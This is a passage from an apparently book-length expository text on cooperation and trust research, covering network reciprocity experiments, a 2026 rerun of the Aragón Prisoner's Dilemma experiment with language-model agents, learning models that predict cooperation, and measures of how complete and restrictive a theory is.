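Later surveys have measured mobility more directly, though usually not in the form that the model uses. In-Mind's *How to win (and lose) friendships across cultures* distinguishes residential mobility, people's movement from place to place, from relational mobility, their freedom to form new relationships and leave old ones. A person who lives in the same house for decades can still have high relational mobility if the city is full of potential new friends and business partners. Agents in the model change neighbourhoods, so its mobility rate is closer to residential mobility, but much of the research on trust concerns relational mobility.

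The findings on relational mobility agree with the rising part of Macy and Sato's curve. In-Mind's *The cross-cultural psychology of Internet privacy concern* describes a survey of social network users in the United States and Japan, in which people who saw more relational mobility around them were more likely to trust strangers. Comparing individuals in this way is more informative than comparing two countries, which differ in many other ways. It still does not establish that mobility causes trust, because trusting people may notice more opportunities to meet others. A general tendency for trust to rise with mobility also does not show whether trust would fall again at some higher rate of mobility.

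Another study in the two countries suggests a different mechanism. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners* reports that, within each country, people who thought others could easily form new relationships were more inclined to return cooperation and less inclined to punish defection. They may have been trying to keep partners who could leave. This would make strangers safer to trust in a mobile society even if nobody had become better at judging character. Macy and Sato's agents cannot behave this way because their probability of cooperating does not depend on a partner's other options.

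## Simulated networks that promote cooperation, tested with people

Researchers have tested another family of simulations more directly than Macy and Sato's, by putting people in the positions of the simulated agents. In these simulations, agents on a fixed network play the Prisoner's Dilemma only with their neighbours. Many produced far more cooperation than a population in which everybody meets everybody, an effect theorists call network reciprocity.

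### Clusters and hubs

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation in which agents occupied the squares of a grid. Each agent either cooperated or defected with all its neighbours, then copied its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than the agent itself.

Cooperation can spread under this rule when cooperators are grouped together. Suppose each agent has four neighbours. Two cooperators who meet earn 7 each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who meets a defector earns 0. A lone cooperator earns nothing while each of its neighbours earns 10, so it switches to defection. But in a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member has two cooperating neighbours and earns 14. The eight defectors around the block each have only one cooperating neighbour and earn 10, so they copy that neighbour, and the block grows from four cooperators to twelve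 in one round.

People's social networks are less regular than a grid, since a few people have many more contacts than the rest. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated scale-free networks, in which most members have few links and a few hubs have many. Cooperation became dominant in these simulations however strong the temptation to defect.

The hubs' high earnings help explain this. Agents compared their total earnings, and with the payoffs above, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours earns 56 even if only half of them cooperate. A defector with two neighbours can earn at most 20. The hub's neighbours therefore tend to copy it, which raises its earnings further. Neighbours also copy a defecting hub, but they then stop cooperating with it and its earnings collapse.

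### The choice of copying rule

Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, showed how much this result depended on agents comparing total earnings. In their model, agents compared average earnings per neighbour instead. The hub in the example would then score 3.5, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours would score 10.

When Wu and colleagues used total earnings, they reproduced Santos and Pacheco's result. When they used averages and changed nothing else, cooperation almost vanished once the reward for defecting against a cooperator exceeded about 1.4 times the reward for mutual cooperation. Under another rule, which let agents occasionally copy a neighbour who had earned less, cooperators died out once the temptation to defect passed a certain level. The results were broadly similar on a network where every agent had four neighbours,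 so the hubs gave no clear advantage.

In slides titled *There is no such thing as network reciprocity*, the physicist Anxo Sánchez called simulations of cooperation on networks "largely 'everything-dependent'". A modeller could get high or low cooperation by changing the copying rule. Nobody had established which rule, if any, people follow, and more simulations could not settle that question.

### An experiment with 1,229 students

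In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 play the game on computers at 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They randomly assigned 625 students to a 25-by-25 lattice, where each player had four neighbours, and 604 to a heterogeneous network, where each player had between 2 and 16.

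The payoffs were 7, 10, 0 and 0, as in the example above. In each round, students had 20 seconds to choose one of two colours, which stood for cooperation and defection. The same choice applied to all of a student's neighbours. If a student ran out of time, the computer chose, usually by repeating the student's last choice. Students made about 90 percent of the choices themselves. After each round, they saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

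The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. They then played 59 control rounds in which the program reshuffled everyone's neighbours each time, so that no cluster could last.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation started at around 60 percent on both networks, dropped quickly to about 40 percent and then drifted down to about 30 percent, following nearly identical curves. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, give averages over the fixed rounds of 36.8 percent on the lattice and 40.5 percent on the heterogeneous network. The averages in the control rounds were 29.2 and 32.2 percent.

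The comparison between the two networks is fairly good evidence, because the students played at the same time and were randomly assigned to a network. The comparison between fixed and reshuffled neighbours is weaker, because every student played the reshuffled rounds second, after cooperation had already declined. The lower averages in those rounds may reflect experience as well as the loss of stable neighbours.

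The experiment also hid the large total earnings that made hubs powerful in Santos and Pacheco's simulation. To prevent students from working out how many links their neighbours had, the program rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the student's own number of links, so students saw something equivalent to average earnings. The reward for defecting against a cooperator was also 10/7 (about 1.43) times the reward for mutual cooperation, which is in the range where Wu and colleagues' version with average earnings produced almost no cooperation. The low cooperation on the heterogeneous network contradicts the expectation that such networks generally help people to cooperate, but it does not rule out every model in which agents copy successful neighbours. The students' individual choices are better evidence about those models.

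### The rule the students followed

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the earnings students saw around them did not predict whether they would cooperate next. Their own last choice did, together with the share of their neighbours who had cooperated. The researchers fitted straight lines to these choices, and the lines give the following chances of cooperating in the next round:

| Student's last choice | Lattice, no neighbour cooperated | Lattice, all cooperated | Heterogeneous, no neighbour cooperated | Heterogeneous, all cooperated |
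|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% | 31% | 28% |

Students who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if their neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had defected showed no such tendency, and on the lattice they were less likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, perhaps to exploit them. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Unlike the behaviour of Fischbacher and Gächter's conditional cooperators, it also depends on the player's own last move.

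These lines help to explain why the network mattered so little. Consider a student on the lattice whose four neighbours always cooperate. In the long run, the student's chance of cooperating, p, satisfies

p = 0.579p + 0.201(1 − p),

which gives 32 percent. If the neighbours never cooperate, the same calculation gives 39 percent. On the heterogeneous network, the figures are 41 percent with cooperating neighbours and 37 percent without. Even these extreme neighbourhoods change a student's long-run behaviour by only a few points, so a network that gathers cooperators together cannot do much to sustain them. The lines average over all the students, including some who nearly always defected, so few individuals may have followed them exactly.

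If the share of cooperators around each student equals the share in the whole population, the lines imply overall cooperation of 37 percent on the lattice and 39 percent on the heterogeneous network. The actual averages were 36.8 and 40.5 percent. This close agreement does not test the rule, because the lines and the averages come from the same choices.

### Whether the prediction came before the experiment

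A better test would take the rule from one experiment and predict another. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, did the first half of this. They used an April 2009 experiment with 169 university students on a 13-by-13 lattice. According to Sánchez, the students' choices in one part of that experiment agreed with copying the best-earning neighbour 71.5 percent of the time. Randomized data agreed with the copying rule equally often, so this figure doesn't support the rule.

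The theory divides players into three types. In one of its examples, 59 percent mostly defect, cooperating a third of the time, and 5 percent mostly cooperate, doing so two-thirds of the time. The remaining 36 percent are moody conditional cooperators. If c is the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the last round, they cooperate with probability

0.345 + 0.64c after cooperating, and
0.224 − 0.072c after defecting.

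Solving these equations for a stable level gives overall cooperation of about 34 percent. The calculation does not use the shape of the network. The researchers also simulated 10,000 agents on a lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, and the levels of cooperation were indistinguishable.

The report on the Aragón experiment describes its results as in full agreement with this theoretical prediction. However, the theory paper is dated 14 January 2012, 25 days after the experiment began on 20 December 2011. The paper's four authors all worked on the experiment too.

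The model's builders may well have derived the result before they saw the new data. The theory paper takes its numbers from the 2009 experiment, which it calls the largest reported to date, and does not mention the one in Aragón. Sánchez's slides also present the theory before the experiment and call the prediction "empirically testable". But the slides were made later, and no earlier dated version of the prediction is known. On the four-grade scale, the prediction therefore counts as a comparison with held-out data that the builders could see, though it would have received the top grade if the paper had been posted a month earlier.

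The theory correctly implied that the two networks would give the same result, and its predicted cooperation level of about 34 percent was roughly right. But it predicted that cooperation would settle within about ten rounds, while the students' cooperation kept slowly falling. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested that some moody cooperators had gradually turned into defectors. That explanation fits the growing number of students who rarely cooperated, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

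Later models were built after the results were known. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) takes its parameters from the Aragón experiment and leaves out the network because the experiment had found no network effect. Its ability to describe that experiment is therefore accommodation of known results, and gives little further reason to think that the network is irrelevant elsewhere.

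### The theorists' reply

Nowak and three colleagues replied that researchers had been testing the wrong claim. Theory did not imply that networks always promote cooperation, only that they do so under certain conditions. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested a condition that Nowak had published with Hisashi Ohtsuki and others in 2006:

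b/c > k,

where b is the benefit a cooperator gives each neighbour, c is the cost of giving it to one neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours.

The condition is easiest to derive on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. The last cooperator in a long row of cooperators has a cooperator on one side and a defector on the other. The cooperating neighbour has cooperators on both sides and earns 2(b − c). The defecting neighbour receives help only from the last cooperator and earns b. If players tend to copy higher earners, the last cooperator is more likely to copy the cooperating neighbour when 2(b − c) > b, which means b/c > 2. With a benefit of 60 and a cost of 10, the cooperating neighbour earns 100 and the defecting neighbour earns 60. With a benefit of 20 and the same cost, both earn 20 and neither has an advantage.

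In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in rings where each person had two neighbours. The benefit of cooperation was six times its cost. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the program reshuffled them. The difference was statistically significant over the second half of the rounds (p = 0.039).

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and varied both sides of the condition. Players had two, four or six neighbours, and the benefit was two, four or six times the cost, which made nine combinations. The condition held at benefit-to-cost ratios of 4 and 6 with two neighbours, and at a ratio of 6 with four neighbours. Each combination had four sessions, each with about 24 people and 15 rounds. The experiment also included reshuffled versions of the three combinations that met the condition.

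Cooperation showed no significant decline after the eighth round when the condition held, but kept falling when it did not. In the last round, the odds that a player cooperated were about twice as high in the favourable combinations, or 1.6 times as high after an adjustment for the ratio itself. Cooperators also formed clusters in the favourable combinations, as the theory implied, and cooperation declined when the program broke up the clusters by reshuffling.

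This is much stronger evidence than a fit to earlier results, because the condition was published in 2006 and has no parameter the researchers could tune to these players. The main uncertainty is how long the cooperation would last, since the second half of a 15-round game is only seven rounds. *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* reports that fixed networks stabilized cooperation again in a later experiment, and that the effect was stronger when neighbourhoods were small.

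Rand and colleagues also used the condition to explain earlier failures. In six experiments where fixed networks had not promoted cooperation, the ratio was never greater than the number of neighbours. One of these, the 2009 experiment in Spain, had a ratio of 5.67 and eight neighbours.

### Whether the condition held in Aragón

The payoffs in Aragón do not divide neatly into a benefit and a cost, but a general version of the ratio works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. In terms of temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs, it is

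(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S) = (10 + 7 − 0 − 0) / (10 + 0 − 7 − 0) = 5.67.

The students on the lattice had four neighbours, and those on the heterogeneous network had 3.13 on average. The condition therefore held on both networks, and cooperation should have been stable, but it fell by about half.

Rand and colleagues acknowledge this and give two reasons to discount the result. The first is that the researchers ran each network only once. Students influenced their neighbours, who influenced others, so the experiment provides two independent observations rather than 1,229. This is a fair point, although both observations went against the condition.

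The second reason is that teenagers may experiment more than older players. Frequent changes of behaviour break up clusters and, in theory, raise the ratio needed for cooperation. The students' choices give this some support. The fitted line for the lattice implies that 42 percent of students who had cooperated and whose neighbours had all cooperated defected in the next round. In the second experiment by Rand and colleagues, the corresponding figure was 5.1 percent when the condition held and 14.1 percent when it did not.

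But the theory does not predict how often people will change their behaviour. If researchers can see the results and then blame any failure on too much experimentation by participants, the condition becomes hard to refute. They could test the explanation by giving teenagers and adults the same payoffs on several networks of each kind, and stating in advance how much switching would prevent stable cooperation.

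The two research groups drew opposite practical lessons. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues wrote that imposing a network structure to promote cooperation "might be a sterile effort", while Rand and colleagues suggested that institutions might improve collaboration simply by organizing who is connected to whom. Neither lesson extends to networks that people can change. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could often drop defectors and link to cooperators.

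### A correct condition with an uncertain mechanism

The success of the condition does not show that people copy successful neighbours. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) points out that the experiments with stable cooperation did not document this behaviour. Rand and colleagues suggest another explanation for the same threshold. A cooperator with k neighbours pays kc in total and receives b from each neighbour who cooperates, so with only one cooperating neighbour, the cooperator gains overall when b > kc. People might therefore cooperate as long as it does not leave them worse off than if everyone defected, without looking at what their neighbours earn.

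Learning from one's own results can also produce the pattern. In the simulations of *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), agents judge their earnings against an aspiration level, and networks promote cooperation under conditions consistent with the experiments. This result qualifies a broader claim by Cimini and Sánchez (2014). In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, they found no network effect under the rules they studied that ignore neighbours' earnings, and described this as a general feature of such rules.

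The break-even rule also fits the Aragón results poorly. Cooperating there never earned less than zero, the amount everyone would have earned if all had defected, so a student following the rule would have kept cooperating.

### Language models in place of the students

In 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, including two of the original experimenters, reran the Aragón experiment with agents controlled by large language models. They used the same networks, payoffs, numbers of rounds and sequence of reshuffled neighbours. In each round, each agent received a prompt listing what it and its neighbours had chosen and earned, and replied with one of two colours.

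They first tried nine models on the lattice, all of which anyone can download. The models produced very different levels of cooperation. The closest overall match to the students was a version of Meta's Llama 4, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study. The table gives the average rate of cooperation, followed in brackets by the standard deviation of individual rates, which measures how much players differed from one another:

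| Condition | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Heterogeneous network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Heterogeneous network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' averages were within 10 points of the students' in every condition. With fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation also fell early and then steadied at similar levels on the two networks. With reshuffled neighbours, however, the agents' averages differed by 12 points between networks, while the students' differed by 3.

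### Why choosing the best of nine is fitting

Choosing one of nine language models to match the lattice data is a form of calibration, with the model as the parameter. Suppose each model's average were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, for reasons unrelated to how people decide. Any one model would then have about a 16 percent chance of coming within 8 points of the students' average, and there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one of nine independent models did. The chosen model missed by 7.7 points. Some of the nine are variants of the same original, which lowers the 79 percent, but a match this close is still weak evidence that the model decides as people do.

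The other three conditions played no part in the choice, so they are held-out tests, although the researchers already had the data. The results on the heterogeneous network are less impressive than they look, because the students behaved almost identically on both networks. A simple baseline that assumes people cooperate as often on the heterogeneous network as on the lattice misses the true average by 3.7 points, while the agents missed it by 9.1.

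The researchers also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected the agents' behaviour. They used colours in the prompts to make a model less likely to recognize the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the prompts reused much of the students' tutorial, including an example about a neighbour called Ferdinand, which had been public since 2012. A model trained on that text could have encountered the experiment and its results, which would be leakage.

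### Similar averages from different behaviour

The researchers' main finding concerns the individuals behind the averages. On the lattice, the students' rates of cooperation varied about two and a half times as much as the agents' did. If 625 identical agents each cooperated at random 29.1 percent of the time for 51 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

√(0.291 × 0.709 / 51) = 0.064,

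or 6.4 points. The agents' figure was 6.9, so they differed from one another hardly more than identical coin-tossers would. The students included people who almost never cooperated and a few who usually did. The second-best of the nine models also produced too little variation.

On the heterogeneous network, the agents' variation looks much more like the students'. This may be because agents with different numbers of neighbours received different information, whereas the students' cooperation showed no clear trend with their number of neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the full distribution of individual cooperation rates with a baseline of identical agents who cooperated at random at the students' average rate. On this network, the baseline was closer to the students than the language model was (a distance of 0.074 against 0.091).

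The agents' decision rules matched the students' behaviour less closely. On the lattice, the chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed between agents and students by an average of 39 percentage points across different levels of cooperation among neighbours. The chance of cooperating after defecting differed by 22 points.

The researchers then replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, since some students might have played that way. They picked this share after trying several, and they present the change as an illustration, without claiming that it makes the model behave like people. The random agents brought the ups and downs of cooperation closer to the students' when neighbours were fixed, and reduced the 39-point error to 25 points, but the agents' decision rules still did not match the students'.

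These differences matter most when someone uses the simulation to predict what would happen under new conditions, such as if some of the players' neighbours always cooperated. The lines fitted to the students' choices imply that the players would hardly change how often they cooperated. The agents often reacted more strongly to their neighbours, so the simulation could predict something quite different even if the agents' average cooperation rate had matched the students' exactly.

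## Predicting cooperation and trust in experiments a model has not seen

The students in Aragón each faced several neighbours at once, but economists more often have people play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. They have published enough of these experiments for a modeller to calibrate a simulation on some and test it on the rest. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, did this with 161 laboratory sessions from 17 papers, in which 2,612 people made 232,298 choices. They aimed to predict each session's cooperation rate without using data on how its participants had played.

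In every session, people play in pairs, and after each round there is a probability δ that the same pair plays another. When a match ends, everyone gets a new partner at random. The payoffs and δ stay the same throughout a session, which typically contains about 20 matches.

### When cooperation is the safer bet

Payoffs differ between experiments, so researchers convert them to a common scale on which each player earns 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l. On this scale, the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so g is 1 and l is 0.5.

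Suppose a player chooses between two strategies at the start of a match. One is to defect in every round. The other, called grim, is to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect from then on. The player has no idea which of the two the partner has chosen and treats them as equally likely. If g and l are both 1 and δ is 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, and the expected payoffs are:

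| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays grim | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Player always defects | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Grim is the safer bet here. In general, it earns 1/(1 − δ) against another grim player and −l against a defector, while constant defection earns 1 + g and 0. The two strategies have the same average when

δ = (g + l) / (1 + g + l),

which is 2/3 when g and l are both 1. A δ of 0.75 exceeds this level by 0.083. This difference is the safety margin, which Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder write as ΔRD. Nobody thinks that real players divide evenly between these two strategies. The calculation is a simple way of measuring how much doubt about a partner a cooperator can afford.

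Standard game theory uses a lower threshold. If each player is certain that the other plays grim, cooperation can last whenever δ is at least g/(1 + g), which is 0.5 in the example. The formula omits the loss from being exploited because neither player expects it to happen. In the invented trench payoffs that follow Axelrod's account, the lower threshold is one in three, but cooperation is the safer choice only when the chance of another day is above one in two.

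The safety margin describes people's behaviour much better than the lower threshold does. In 28 sessions, δ was high enough for cooperation to last in theory, but the margin was negative, and people cooperated only 18.6 percent of the time. That is closer to the 10.5 percent in the 20 sessions where δ was below the lower threshold than to the 53.6 percent in the 113 sessions with a positive margin.

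### How the simulated players learn

In the simulation, only the first move of each match depends on the payoffs and on experience. A player opens with cooperation with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × safety margin + experience))).

Experience starts at zero. After each match, the program multiplies the player's total payoff by a learning rate, λ. It adds the result to the player's experience if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts it if the player opened with defection.

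After the first round, every player follows the same fixed rule. The estimated probability that a player cooperates is 99.5 percent if both players cooperated in the previous round, 35.5 percent if one did, and 1.2 percent if neither did. These three probabilities and α, β and λ make six parameters. The average estimates are −0.268 for α, 1.291 for β and 0.182 for λ.

With g and l at 1 and δ at 0.75, a new player opens with cooperation 46 percent of the time. The chance for the second match depends on what happened in the first:

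| First match | Player's payoff | Chance of opening the next match with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate for four rounds | 4 | 64% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 46% |
| Player cooperates, partner defects, then both defect | −1 | 42% |
| Player defects, partner cooperates, then both defect | 2 | 37% |

Exploiting a partner therefore discourages cooperation more than being exploited does. Long matches between cooperators have the largest effect and are more common when δ is high.

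The safety margin has little direct effect on the first match. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 increases opening cooperation only from 43 to 53 percent. But the payoffs and δ also determine which opening move earns more, so cooperation rates in different settings diverge as players learn. By the last match, learning accounts for about 88 percent of the variation the model predicts between settings. Similarly, in the experiments, opening cooperation rose during sessions with a margin above 0.15, fell when the margin was negative, and stayed near 50 percent in between.

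### Tests on sessions left out of the calibration

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the sessions into ten groups. They calibrated the model on nine groups, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every session. For each prediction, simulated players with no experience played the same number of matches as the real participants, with the same payoffs and match lengths. People cooperate more when matches happen to run long, so using the real match lengths gives the model a small advantage over a real forecaster, who would know them only if the experimenters had drawn them beforehand.

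The comparison included machine-learning methods, which look for patterns in a session's payoffs, match lengths and other features without any theory of how people play. The first column of the table shows typical errors in predicting average cooperation, in percentage points. These are the square roots of the published squared errors. The other two columns show results from harder tests.

| Method | Left-out sessions | Left-out range of safety margins | Second halves of left-out sessions |
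|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Straight line based on the safety margin | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Simulated learners | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

In the first test, a straight line based on the safety margin removes 63 percent of the constant prediction's squared error, and the simulation removes 73 percent. Most of the simulation's success therefore comes from the safety margin, which anyone can calculate by hand. The simulation's lead over the straight line is statistically significant, but its lead over the best machine-learning method is not.

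The first test was fairly easy because the 161 sessions used only 28 combinations of payoffs and δ, so a left-out session often had close copies among the sessions used for calibration. For the second test, the researchers split the combinations into five ranges of the safety margin and predicted each range from the other four. All the methods did worse, but the simulation lost the least accuracy. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, had a typical error of 21.3 points, well above the straight line's.

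For the third test, they calibrated the methods on the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. The simulation again had the smallest error. It can represent a longer session by running for more matches, whereas the machine-learning methods have to extrapolate beyond their calibration data.

All three tests use held-out data that the model builders could see. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder had examined all the data before settling on their rules, and they cite its patterns as a reason for letting only the first move change. Leaving sessions out protects against overfitting the six parameters, but not against designing the rules around the data.

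However, this is unlikely to explain the result. They also tried versions with extra parameters, two types of player, or learning in every round. These had typical errors between 11.7 and 12.0 points, so a lucky choice among them could have improved the score very little. Versions in which players learned to choose between fixed strategies did worse. One of these, in which players chose between tit for tat and constant defection and sometimes made mistakes, had an error of 13.8 points, no better than the straight line's.

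Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also checked whether their method could identify a wrong model. In an online appendix, they describe creating artificial data from their own model, from a version whose players had varied parameters, and from a rival model in which players learn fixed strategies. They then ran the same comparison on each set of data. The correct model did significantly better in 99.9, 70.7 and 97.8 percent of samples respectively, and the wrong one never did. A false success against this rival is therefore very unlikely, though there may be other rivals that nobody has tried.

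The article also contains a prediction that nobody could yet test because there were too few suitable experiments. If g + l stays the same but g makes up more of the total, the safety margin does not change, but the simulation implies less cooperation when the margin is high and more when it is low. A new experiment would be a prospective test of this prediction and would also distinguish the simulation from the straight line, which predicts no change.

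### Thirty game designs

An earlier model dealt with a wider variety of games. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) combined 168,386 decisions from eight published data sets covering 30 game designs. Some games had a known last round, some had payoffs that depended partly on chance, and in some the computer occasionally reversed a player's choice.

Nay and Vorobeychik's model has two formulas. One gives the probability that a player cooperates in the first round, based on the payoffs and other rules. The other gives the probability for later rounds and also uses both players' previous moves. They left out one of the 30 game designs at a time, calibrated the formulas on the other 29, and had simulated players play the omitted game.

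The full model's typical error in predicting average cooperation was 12.6 points, compared with 20.3 for a constant prediction. An established learning model had an error of 19.4 points, but it could use only the payoffs, not the other rules. The first-round formula alone had a slightly lower error than the full model, at 11.3 points, though the difference was not significant. This agrees with Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's finding that opening moves largely determine what follows.

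The full model was better suited to predicting changes over time, and in many games the cooperation it predicted rose and fell with actual cooperation. In four of the 30 games, however, the two tended to move in opposite directions.

Leaving out a whole design is a stricter test than leaving out a session. But 28 of the 30 designs came from data sets that contributed at least one other design, so the calibration data usually included games that the same researchers had run in a similar way. Leaving out all the designs from one data set at a time would show how much these games helped the predictions.

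Nay and Vorobeychik also report that, when given the players' actual previous moves, the model predicted the next move with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for their constant baseline. A better baseline would be to predict that people repeat their last move, which was right 84.6 percent of the time in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data. People in these games change their behaviour so rarely that high accuracy from one move to the next is weak evidence for a model.

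Machine learning has a clearer advantage in predicting individual moves. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, their learning model predicted 87.6 percent of moves correctly, and gradient boosting predicted about 91 percent. The simulation can therefore predict averages well without capturing everything predictable about individuals.

### A competition with hidden results

A competition can prevent modellers from adjusting their rules to the test data. In *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* (2011), Ert, Erev and Roth invited researchers to predict choices in games involving trust, reciprocity and fairness. This series of contests aims at predicting behaviour "rather than merely fitting previous results", according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Choice Prediction Competition* page.

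Each game has two players. The first can choose Out, which fixes both payoffs, or In, which lets the second player choose between two other pairs of payoffs. In one game, Out gives each player $7. If the first player chooses In, the second player decides whether the first loses $1 and the second loses $7, or the first gets $8 and the second loses $1. A selfish first player who expects a selfish partner should choose In to gain an extra dollar. Only 14 percent of first players did, although all the second players chose the option that paid the first player $8. Those who chose Out may have wanted to spare their partner a loss, or they may not have trusted their partner to choose sensibly.

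The organizers had a computer draw 240 games, with payoffs between −$8 and $8, and divided them into two sets of 120. In the first experiment, 116 people played games from the first set at a Harvard laboratory. They learned nothing about their partners' choices until the end. The organizers published the results and several baseline models in January 2011. Researchers had until 1 December to submit computer programs to predict choices in the second set, and the organizers kept the results for that set secret until then.

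*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports that separate competitions for predicting the first and second players each received 14 entries. The winning program for first players had a mean squared error of 0.00735, or about 8.6 percentage points in a typical game. For second players, the winning error was 0.00346, or about 5.9 points. The organizers' baseline ranked eighth for first players, with an error of 0.00853, and eleventh for second players, with an error of 0.00415.

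This is a held-out test on data the builders could not see. With 14 entries, some of the winner's lead may still have been luck, but everyone knew the number of attempts. The test did not show whether the models would work in new circumstances, because both experiments used the same methods, participant pool and procedure for drawing games.

The gap between the winner and the baseline is small partly because the data are limited. In the first experiment, only about 29 people in each role played each game, so chance affected the recorded percentages. Judging by the first players' choices, even a perfect model would have had a squared error of about 0.0033. If the second experiment was similar, the winner removed a little more than a fifth of the baseline's avoidable error.

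The overall score is also a weak measure of how well a program predicts trust, because a program could do badly on the trust games and still score well. The procedure for drawing games produced only about 6.5 percent trust games, or roughly eight in each set. In these games, choosing In helps the second player, but returning the favour lowers the second player's own payoff. Many of the other games had an option that was clearly best for the first player or for both.

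Still, the competition produced useful evidence before anyone submitted an entry. Well-known theories assume that people dislike inequality or care about others' payoffs in some fixed way. A baseline that mixed seven simple strategies, such as choosing selfishly, avoiding the worst outcome or helping the poorer player, fit the first set better than these theories. Ert and colleagues called this surprising and hoped the competition would clarify it.

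### Completeness and restrictiveness

An error of 8.6 points is hard to judge without knowing how small the error could have been. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − smallest possible error).

A theory that does no better than the baseline scores 0 percent, and one that predicts as well as the available information allows scores 100 percent. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) explains why the smallest possible error differs between games. A perfect prediction is possible if everyone makes the same choice, but if people divide almost evenly between the options, no theory that uses only the payoffs can do much better than guessing.

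The competition's first experiment provides an example. Ert and colleagues calibrated the seven-strategy model on 60 games and tested it on the other 60. For first players, its squared error was 0.0142, compared with 0.0524 for the assumption that everyone is selfish and expects others to be. With a smallest possible error of about 0.0033, completeness is

(0.0524 − 0.0142) / (0.0524 − 0.0033) = 78 percent.

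Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did not have enough data to estimate completeness well, but their figures suggest that their model leaves little room for improvement. Among sessions with the same payoffs and δ, average cooperation in the second half of the session had a variance of 0.0196, while the simulation's squared error was 0.0220. A theory that used only the payoffs and δ could therefore do just slightly better, though one that also used the match lengths might improve further.

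Early luck with partners and match lengths, which drove simulated groups apart, may explain why identical games can turn out so differently. In one setting with a safety margin of 0.11, the researchers simulated groups of 14 players for 10,000 matches. Every player started with the same rule, but final cooperation ranged from 0 to 79 percent in the middle 90 percent of runs. One real session with such a margin is therefore weak evidence for or against any model.

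A high completeness score is less impressive if a theory could have fitted almost any results. Restrictiveness measures this by fitting the theory to made-up data:

restrictiveness = theory's average error on made-up data / baseline's average error on the same data.

A restrictiveness score of 0 means the theory can fit any data, and a score near 1 means it fits arbitrary data hardly better than the baseline. For example, the matching model of giving can reproduce any two positive averages, so its restrictiveness is 0 for records of two rounds. It cannot reproduce most random sequences of six averages, so it is more restrictive for longer records.

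The best theories score high on both measures because they fit real data well and would have fitted most other data badly. Restrictiveness is closely related to b in the Bayesian argument, the probability that an unsound model would match the evidence. Researchers can calculate restrictiveness before running an experiment, but the result depends on which made-up data they consider reasonable. If they include only made-up records in which giving declines, the matching model will seem much less restrictive than if giving can rise and fall at random.

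The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a related score in 1991 for theories that predict a set of possible outcomes. The score is the share of correct predictions minus the share of all outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows half of all outcomes and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.4, while one that allows a tenth and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.5. A theory that allows everything is always right and scores 0. *S Equilibrium* (2023) uses this score to compare three theories of how people play 13 games.

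More recently, *Theory as data compression* (2026) weighed fit against complexity in models of fairness and reciprocity. It used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. A model of purely selfish players predicts that the second player always defects, so a single cooperative reply contradicts it. Allowing random errors made the models slightly more complex, but the improvement in fit outweighed the added complexity.

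### Trust outside the laboratory

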